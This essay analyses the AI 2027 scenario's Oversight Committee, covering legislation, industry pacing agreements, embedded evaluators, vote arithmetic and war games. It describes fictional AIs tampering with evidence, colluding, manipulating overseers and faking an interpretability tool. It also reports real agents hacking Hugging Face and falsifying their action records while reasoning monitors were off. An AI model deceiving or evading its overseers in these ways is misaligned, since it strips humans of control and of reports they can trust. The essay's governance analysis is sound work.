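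The evidence against Agent-4 might not be enough to trigger the bill. Agent-4's misalignment fits the definition of lost control, but the Secretary would have to conclude that it was pursuing its own goals, and the committee can't settle that question. The experiment in which noise improved Agent-4's performance would probably count as structured testing, but the thoughts about takeover that surfaced during unrelated work would be more useful evidence. The Oversight Committee has more freedom because it can stop the model on suspicion alone.

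The Hugging Face attack exposes a similar problem. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the attack, and Roll Call (2026) mentioned the escape in its report on the proposal. But the attack began during a company test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have applied. Lieu's office also acknowledges that the bill leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

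### If several companies share the lead

All these powers would work differently in AI 2027, because OpenBrain has a clear lead. When the story introduces the company, its competitors are three to nine months behind, which is an enormous gap at Agent-4's pace. The committee worries about only one competitor, DeepCent. By overseeing one company, it can therefore set the pace for the whole country.

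The real industry is more crowded than the one in the scenario. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the passage of Amodei's announcement that StanislavKrym quotes. If OpenBrain had equally close competitors, a pause might let them take the lead. The committee would need authority over them too, and then OpenBrain's executives would be voting on what their competitors could do. Courts would probably object, as they did with the coal producers in 1936.

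A follow-up scenario, written in early 2026 with the AI Futures Project's team, explores this possibility. Its premise is that several companies were already competing for the lead and would probably continue to. Two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. At first, the close race makes everyone more reckless. NeuroMorph releases a model that removes a safety check from hospital software to make the software faster, and four patients die.

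Later, competition makes it easier to stop Agent-4. After the leak, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders the Elaris model and Agent-4 to test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 tampers with the evidence, so the results are ambiguous, but government experts judge that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. The President has it shut down. The United States can fall back on the Elaris model, but it drops behind China for the first time.

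The Oversight Committee appears only after the President has moved most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. It takes charge of decisions that matter for national security, and the United States later offers its closest allies limited votes on the most serious ones. The committee has a lot of power, but it never votes on Agent-4. The President decides that on expert advice, so the decision is more like the Commerce Department's June 2026 order than a 6–4 vote.

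Competition may not fully explain the better decision, because the follow-up also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent. The shutdown doesn't remove the danger, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it later spreads its weights around the world. In the end, misaligned AIs get three quarters of space in a deal with the American model.

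### Limits for the whole industry

With several companies near the front, many people in the industry came to favour a common limit. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan explains that a company slowing down alone would risk falling behind less cautious competitors, so the labs wanted a neutral party to check compliance.

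The AI Futures Project went further that month with a new plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly and share everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. This is almost the opposite of the slowdown ending, in which one company absorbs its competitors' computing power and a small committee controls the result.

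By November the companies were making specific proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation to limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves and to govern the overall pace of frontier AI, though he still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI labs would agree on the limits and would have to put safeguards in place before each step up.

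A limit of this kind needs a measurement that everyone accepts. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Even with a better measure, someone would have to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough for it to go further. That is much like the question facing the Oversight Committee, except that the answer would bind several companies.

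Any agreement between competitors also carries a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers have yet to prove that there was an agreement, and companies can support the same policy without making one. But a signed deal to hold back products would give the subscribers a much stronger case.

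Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act might offer some antitrust protection if the government sponsored it. AI 2027 largely avoids this problem because OpenBrain can slow down without a deal with its American competitors.

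### Which parts of the committee now exist

| Feature in AI 2027 | Closest real counterpart in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A committee can hold back a leading model. | OpenAI's committee has formally requested two delays. |
| The government has leverage over the company. | The Commerce Department got two Anthropic models taken offline. |
| A committee decides whether the company may use its own model. | OpenAI's committee might have this power, but the contract terms are secret. |
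| Officials and executives vote together. | No known body does this. |
| One decision sets the pace for the country. | No company has a large enough lead. |

Outside evaluators now work inside some companies too, but they can only report what they find.

The joint vote is the most distinctive missing feature, and the White House has had chances to ask for something like it. In May 2026, the administration was considering a working group that could oversee tests of powerful models before their release, according to *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). In September, after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, President Trump met technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

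The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of each company's board, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and the board committees are part of the companies' own governance. Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

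So far, the real administration has either trusted the companies to police themselves or, when it saw a threat to national security, given an order. This is some evidence against AI 2027's guess that a worried White House would demand a share in management. The evidence is limited because the President in the story faces a model that may be plotting against its developer and a company that is becoming too powerful.

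## What the committee is told, and by whom

Even with seats in a company's management, White House officials would still depend on that company for information. In the scenario, everyone who briefs the Oversight Committee about Agent-4 in October 2027 works for OpenBrain.

### The October briefings

Bad news about Agent-4 reaches the government late. OpenBrain's executives argue over the safety team's memo in tense meetings, but AI 2027 doesn't mention anyone sending the memo to the government before a whistleblower leaks it.

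Once the committee exists, the worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, so there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that the United States could slow down and still keep its lead over DeepCent only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty.

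The officials could check some of this, because American intelligence agencies presumably have their own estimate of how far behind DeepCent is. But the officials have no comparable source on Agent-4. The military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team are there to keep spies out, not to judge whether the model is honest.

It helps that the committee hears a real disagreement. Courts rely on opposing sides to inform a jury that knows less than either of them. But lawyers can look for new evidence, while both sides at OpenBrain are arguing over the same few clues. In AI 2027, only about ten alignment researchers work inside OpenBrain's secure site. They have many copies of Agent-3 to help them, but can't trust it to tell good alignment research from research that merely looks good. The two sides are also unequal, because company leaders sit on the committee, and some of the executives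 who argue for continuing can probably vote for it too.

The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. The plan, as AI 2027 describes it, includes no test that Agent-4 has to pass. It could also leave the committee knowing less than before, because retraining the model until the warning signs stop would remove the best evidence of a problem even if the problem remained. OpenBrain does roughly this in the race ending.

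### When the AI controls the evidence

After the vote to continue, the alignment team keeps asking Agent-4 to explain its research. Agent-4 replies that the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Some of the work really is too complicated, which makes the excuse hard to challenge. The team writes more urgent memos, and the company ignores them.

Agent-5, which arrives in November, manages the committee directly. It has access to OpenBrain's internal messages and is better at office politics than any group of humans. It can tell what would make the members halt AI development, and it makes sure they never see it. It also produces polished evidence that it deserves more trust, including a tool for inspecting AI thoughts that works whenever people test it but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Agents 2, 3 and 4 still monitor it, but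 the first two are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this takes much persuasion. They write that the committee decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, and that nothing bad has happened since. By the scenario's own dates, the vote was only the month before, but a month without incident could still reassure people who don't suspect that anyone is hiding bad news.

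The committee has what economists call a principal-agent problem. It is the principal, and it relies on an agent, OpenBrain, that knows more and may want something different. OpenBrain has the same problem with Agent-4, so the evidence passes through both Agent-4 and OpenBrain before it reaches the committee.

A principal can often supervise an agent without understanding the agent's work. For example, a patient who knows nothing about surgery can compare surgeons by their patients' survival rates. This works if the surgeons can't falsify the figures and if bad results appear early enough to act on. The committee can't supervise Agent-5 this way. Agent-5 controls all the evidence, so reading it carefully doesn't help, and the members would learn that Agent-5 had turned against them only when it was too late.

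The gap also widens as the AI improves. Agent-4's internal language is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to humans, so fewer monitors can follow each new model. Agent-5's talent for manipulation is speculative, but a company could mislead the committee without it, by passing on only favourable results.

### What outsiders add in the slowdown ending

The several dozen outside researchers who join OpenBrain in the slowdown ending increase its alignment expertise fivefold and make groupthink less likely. They question frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, which can't confer with one another, and compare the answers. Police question suspects the same way, and the method doesn't require the questioners to be as clever as the suspects. The questioning exposes the contradictions that get Agent-4 shut down.

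The outside experts arrive only after the vote, though. The members who vote to slow down have seen the same inconclusive evidence as those who vote to continue. OpenBrain also vets the experts, and the choice matters because, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, alignment is so unsettled that someone can nearly always find an expert who will call a given approach safe. DeepCent later relies on a strategy that seems fine to everyone present, but the strategy fails.

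The other new source of information is the AI's own reasoning. OpenBrain avoids training Safer-1's English thoughts to look nice, because that could teach the model to hide its plans. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see how. OpenBrain gives up a lot of speed for this, since Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times faster, while Agent-4 could make it 70 times faster.

By February 2028, the CEO consults Safer-3 on most of his decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics. Its 400,000 copies prepare reports on the questions they expect these leaders to ask. The leaders once again depend on an AI for information, and no human staff could read all its reasoning. They are better off than in the race ending mainly because the alignment work succeeded.

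Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the committee might never have had a warning to discuss. They think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4 scheming. Outside researchers would then have to find the problem without a memo to guide them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders now have much better access to real AI companies than they did when AI 2027 appeared. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that internal access matters because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, which is how the company in the scenario uses Agent-4.

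Anthropic went further in October, when it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much weaker terms when they assessed the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it didn't remove anything.

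That August report also shows why it helps to have someone inside. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Readers of the public version could easily have missed how close the company was to that threshold.

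METR then studied Anthropic's pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions but explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the missing material. On 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to supply it because it was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

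Redactions like these would matter less to the Oversight Committee, because it is inside the company and its contract could entitle it to everything the evaluators saw. It would have more reason to worry about whether the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The social ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. A government could fix the lack of authority by writing the evaluators' access into its contract, but Anthropic's voluntary arrangement lacks that protection.

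OpenAI's terms are tighter. In September, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns by trial and error. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will work under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly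 to OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The same condition on reports to the Oversight Committee would be a serious problem, because OpenBrain's executives could hold up a warning from their own safety team.

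### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so even honest executives could not have briefed a committee about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they were not running during these tests. MINT Research cites OpenAI's estimate that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

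The inquiry that followed is the closest real example of what the Oversight Committee would have needed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and agreed to seven questions. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. A committee deciding whether to keep using a model would want to know all three.

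The findings changed as the investigators received more data. On the first visit, they started with about 80 transcripts of agents' work and received 200 more on request. They got the full 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board only late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. After the second visit, OpenAI calculated that their transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 more, some of which they already had, for a total of roughly 1,300.

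Wijk and colleagues learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own action records. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always as small tests. They also worked out that one agent had been organising much of the agents' effort. OpenAI cooperated throughout, but it still took more than two weeks to get them a nearly complete set of transcripts. If they had reported to a committee after the first visit, its members would have missed some of the most alarming findings.

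Three people couldn't read all this material, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Those copies produced more than a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The copies also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, which could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. They still think they could not have done the job in the time available without it.

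OpenBrain's safety team has a similar problem with Agent-3, except that Agent-3 is monitoring a model much more capable than itself.

### What a committee of ten would need

The committee's members are executives and officials with other jobs, so they would need investigators. Thirty to fifty specialists seems a reasonable guess. Several dozen outsiders are enough in the slowdown ending. Three people struggled with an incident involving 1,200 agents, and Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies. OpenBrain should not choose or pay the investigators, who would need security clearances before the crisis began. Some should be sceptical of the case against Agent-4, so that the committee doesn't replace one set of biases with another.

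For a thorough inquiry, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model behind the attack. The Oversight Committee's investigators would need to question Agent-4 on computers it doesn't help run, and to talk to employees without their managers' approval. The safety team should also be able to send its memos directly to the committee.

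The records need protection too. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over servers that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues consider it unlikely that the agents had altered the board much, but can't rule that out. Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so the committee would have even more reason to distrust any records on the company's network.

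Time would be the hardest thing to get. At Agent-4's pace of a year's progress a week, even a short investigation would fall far behind if the model kept working:

| Real investigation | People | Duration | Agent-4's progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's attempt to break part of Anthropic's monitoring and security | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 years |
| Hugging Face inquiry, from agreement to publication | 3 | 4 weeks | 4 years |
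| METR's study of Anthropic's pace | About 2.5 full-time | 11 weeks | 11 years |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | About 17 years |

Even in the shortest of these, the one tester found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. But the committee could not wait even three weeks for results while Agent-4 kept designing its successor. It would have to suspend Agent-4 before investigating, and a four-week inquiry would use up about half the two-month lead over DeepCent.

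The slowdown ending roughly follows this order, but OpenBrain gets from the vote to Safer-1 in about a month. The Hugging Face investigators needed more than half that time just to get most of the data, from a company that was trying to help them. To match the scenario's pace, the committee would need to have its staff in place, with access, before the leak.

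## The 6–4 vote to race or slow down

The committee has no such staff in October, so its members vote based on what they already have. They choose among three proposals. The worried researchers want to stop all internal use of Agent-4, their opponents want to carry on, and the CEO suggests a compromise that adds safeguards but continues at almost full speed.

AI 2027 reduces these to two outcomes, continuing or slowing down to reassess, and doesn't give the wording of the motion, which could decide the result. Suppose four members want to stop Agent-4, three want the compromise and three want no change, and everyone at either extreme ranks the compromise second. The compromise then beats stopping by 6–4 and beats no change by 7–3. A CEO who wanted to keep Agent-4 running could therefore win with a plan that hesitant members could call responsible, even if most members didn't trust Agent-4.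 The race ending resembles this, since OpenBrain's official story is that extra safety measures will make its AI more trustworthy.

### The case for each side

Members who want to continue can fairly say that nobody has caught Agent-4 doing anything wrong. Both the adversarial tests and the probes that detect thoughts about takeover are prone to false alarms. Even if Agent-4 is misaligned, it runs in secure data centres with Agent-3 watching it, so perhaps it can't do much harm. DeepCent is two months behind, will not wait, and is training its models in much the same way. If OpenBrain stops and DeepCent doesn't, the world may get a misaligned superintelligence anyway, and Americans would have even less influence over it.

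The researchers have a good answer to the objection that the evidence is inconclusive. OpenBrain's alignment team has experimented on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the experiments produce reasonably clear evidence that a scheming model would keep scheming through training and that the company couldn't tell. So if Agent-4 is scheming, the committee should expect to see roughly this kind of inconclusive evidence. The experiments also undermine the CEO's compromise, which relies on more training.

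Two members who agree completely about Agent-4 could still vote differently, because how much suspicion justifies slowing down depends on how bad they think it would be to lose the lead. For example, suppose slowing down makes DeepCent 50 percentage points more likely to take the lead, and a member considers that a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. Slowing down is then as bad as a 5-point increase in the risk of takeover, so the member should vote for it if continuing adds more than 5 points. A member who considers a Chinese lead half as bad as a takeover should vote to slow down only if continuing adds more than 25 points.

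Real AI developers also feel pulled both ways. In September 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Yet Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that people inside the companies increasingly doubt that any of them could safely hold back without outside help.

### Sabotage or a treaty

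The two ways to slow down without losing the lead are military sabotage and a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme and unlikely to the people in the room. Later events in the story make the choice look less stark.

In the slowdown ending, the US sabotages DeepCent without missiles. American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow the Chinese company by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% by February. OpenBrain still loses its lead at first. It recovers mainly because the President has merged its American competitors into it, which gives it five times DeepCent's computing power. By February, Safer-3 speeds up AI research 200-fold, against 150-fold for DeepCent's model. The members who warned about losing the lead were therefore right that it would happen, but wrong about how long it would last. They could hardly have counted on the merger in October, when nobody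 had promised them one.

China joins the European, Indian, Israeli and Russian calls for a pause in the same month as the vote. A country that is behind has reason to want a pause, so China's call is weak evidence that it would keep to a treaty. It would still be easy to find out what China was offering. By November in the race ending, China's General Secretary is frightened enough by his own researchers' case that AI is misaligned to offer unprecedented concessions. In the slowdown ending, diplomats discuss a deal in December, but the two governments don't make one because neither wants to be seen giving in or trusts the technology for detecting violations.

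Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the single-round version, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. This fairly describes the scenario's winter of 2027–28. But the model assumes that each side gains from getting ahead. If both governments came to believe that the winner would lose control of its own AI, defecting would be less attractive. The General Secretary comes to believe more or less that about the winner.

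Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, now argues publicly for a deal. Axios reports that he wants AI development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

### What each vote sets in motion

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain's quick fixes are a change to the Spec and a little retraining with a new technique. The safety team keeps looking for ways to catch misalignment, but Agent-4 is now more careful, and within about a month Agent-5 is in use inside the company. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of control, which gives the committee roughly two months to change its mind. The committee never sees a reason to do so because Agent-5 controls what evidence reaches it.

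The vote to slow down gives the researchers much less than they asked for. The faction that wants speed is still strong, so OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running and at first only locks its shared memory. Half a million copies (300,000 in the race ending) had been exchanging thoughts directly, and now have to message each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read what they write. The copies can no longer coordinate, so they have to invent new lies to cover old ones, and the alignment team uses the lies it finds to train a better lie detector. OpenBrain had ignored its earlier detectors because they raised so many false alarms.

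OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after the outside researchers catch it lying. According to a footnote, this was enough evidence for OpenBrain's leaders and would have been "far more than enough" for most people. OpenBrain still uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, according to another footnote, because unassisted humans can't keep up with the research and the company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control.

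The committee can vote to slow down without settling whether Agent-4 is misaligned. It only has to agree to a step that would slow progress but make the answer easier to find. A cautious executive could more easily vote for that than for an immediate shutdown, which makes the slowdown ending more believable.

### The arithmetic of ten votes

After the same events, the Committee votes 6–4 to race in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present in the race ending. The vote is a device for splitting the story, and its margin doesn't indicate how likely either ending is. Its authors considered the race ending more plausible.

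The 6–4 margin makes the decision look fragile. If one member of the majority switched, the vote would be a 5–5 tie, which AI 2027 has no rule for, and a second switch would give the other side the win.

The table below is only an illustration. It assumes that ten members decide independently, each with the same chance of favouring a slowdown.

| Chance that each member favours slowing | At least six vote to slow | 5–5 tie | At least six vote to continue |
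|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| 60% | 63% | 20% | 17% |

Ties are common enough that the committee would need a rule for them. Under ordinary meeting rules a tied motion fails, so a tie on a motion to stop Agent-4 leaves it running, while a tie on a motion to keep using it stops it. If each member has a 50% chance of favouring a slowdown, the chance of a slowdown is 38% with the first motion and 62% with the second. Raising every member's chance from 50% to 60% would have about the same effect as this change of wording. The checkpoint rule that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, under which a project must justify going further, would settle ties in favour of stopping.

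Real members wouldn't decide independently, because they all hear the same briefings. Suppose the researchers have even odds of presenting their case well, and each member has an 80% chance of favouring a slowdown if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. Each member's overall chance is still 50%, but the chance of a tie falls from 25% to under 3%, and the chance of a 6–4 split in either direction falls from 41% to 9%. Members who react alike will usually produce a lopsided vote, so a 6–4 result suggests that something besides the briefing divides them, most obviously whom they work for.

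The "several government employees" on the committee sound like a minority, but there could be five of them. Assuming ten seats and a majority of six, the split determines who needs whom:

| Company seats | Government seats | Executives needed to slow down, if every official agrees | Officials needed to continue, if every executive agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
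| 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

With six company seats, the executives could win the vote to continue without any official's support. The 6–4 result in the race ending would then be a split between company and government, and the government's oversight would amount to a recorded objection. With five seats each, either side would need a vote from the other. The officials would not necessarily be the cautious ones. A defence official might fear DeepCent more than the executives do, and an executive who had read the safety team's memo closely might be the most frightened person on the committee.

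If both groups vote as blocs, the committee really has two voters, the CEO and whoever instructs the officials.

### Whether a president would wait for the result

The officials presumably work for the President, who isn't mentioned as a member in October. He could tell them how to vote, and he has good reason to, because the alternatives to racing are military strikes or a treaty, and the committee can't order either. In both endings he makes such decisions himself. In the race ending, when China offers its concessions, OpenBrain's leaders ask him why he would stop while winning, and he nods. In the slowdown ending, he consults the committee and his advisers in February 2028 before choosing to try to defeat China.

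It would be strange for the President to keep control of China policy but leave Agent-4 to a vote, since the case for keeping Agent-4 is mostly about China. He might do it to share the blame, or because he needs OpenBrain's engineers to carry out whatever he decides. It seems at least as likely that he would hear both sides and decide himself. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the follow-up scenario with several close competitors, gives him the decision to shut Agent-4 down.

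President Truman faced a similar choice over the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October, the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, met under J. Robert Oppenheimer to consider a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present opposed it. Six thought the United States should commit itself never to build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to make that commitment part of an attempt to get other countries to renounce it too. The advisers also argued that America's existing atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack. The commission's five members then split 3–2 against the programme.

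None of this bound Truman. He sought advice from the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who still had doubts. On 31 January 1950 they met him for about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead.

People still disagree about whether Truman was right to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, later argued that the United States could have waited without much danger because it would have had time to catch up. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, thought Stalin would have pressed on whatever the Americans did. York and Sakharov could both be right. The precedent is discouraging for the Oversight Committee because the advisers' votes mattered so little once Truman had asked whether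 the Soviets could build the bomb.

One case can't establish how presidents usually behave, and this one differs from the Agent-4 decision in two ways. Truman had less reason to stop, because a hydrogen bomb, unlike Agent-4, can't scheme against the laboratory that builds it. But he controlled the programme through a government agency, whereas the President in AI 2027 needs a private company to cooperate. That company might therefore get a real vote on the decision, while Truman's advisers could only make their case to him.

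### What happens when people play it out

Tabletop exercises are the closest thing to an experiment on such choices. AI 2027 drew on roughly 25 of them but does not report how many ended in a slowdown.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI employee Adler describes playing the AI in one of the AI Futures Project's games. About a dozen people each had a role, such as the President, his chief of staff or the whole AI safety community. AI advanced at the pace forecast in AI 2027, and each 30-minute round covered a few months. A dice roll set the values of Adler's AI. It wasn't evil, but it would choose its own preservation over doing right by humanity.

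This design is better for exploring a whole crisis than for testing one meeting. The leak, the new committee and the vote all happen within a month, so they would take up only part of a single round. If the organisers set the dice so that misaligned values are likely, more games will go badly, and the results will partly reflect what the organisers already believed.

The outcome seems to depend a lot on which government is worried about AI. One player took part in two of the project's games. In one, the American government was more competent and more alarmed about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was alarmed, and the AIs won easily because China had little to offer an American government and a leading company that weren't concerned about a takeover. Two games are too few to show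 much, and the organisers assigned the attitudes in advance, but the results are consistent with the suspicion that the President's views would matter more than the committee's voting rules.

RAND runs its own series of simulations, and its *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. RAND's Rich Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. In the games closest to AI 2027, participants play senior national security officials who discuss a crisis and recommend a course to the President. They don't outvote anyone, and no company is guaranteed a seat.

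*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game about a race with China. Participants first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach human-level AI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has already reached it and asks for government support. The participants split much as the Oversight Committee does. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed America up. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. The summary doesn't give the numbers on each side. Participants disagreed about whether whoever reached human-level AI first would keep the advantage, and the more they believed this, the more seriously they took options that could destabilise relations with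 China.

The executives' case in AI 2027 also rests on the belief that two months could decide who controls the future. Participants in RAND's game wanted the government to be able to check such a belief quickly.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a second game, in which an AI is already out of control. The researchers ran it four times, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly analysts. Each session lasted two hours. In the game, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls.

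The responses depended on whom participants blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Locking Agent-4's memory is a step of this kind because it helps if Agent-4 is scheming and only slows progress somewhat if it isn't. That may be why six members can agree on it.

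*Intelligence Rising*, a game that academics have developed since 2019, has the longest published record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games over four years, in which players acted as government leaders and company executives. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) quotes the paper's finding that a race between companies generally emerges, with firms stressing safety to governments but often giving it lower priority internally. OpenBrain's CEO behaves this way. The finding comes from facilitators' observations across many games, so it is better evidence that the pattern recurs than of how often it would occur in reality.

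### Agent-4's own vote

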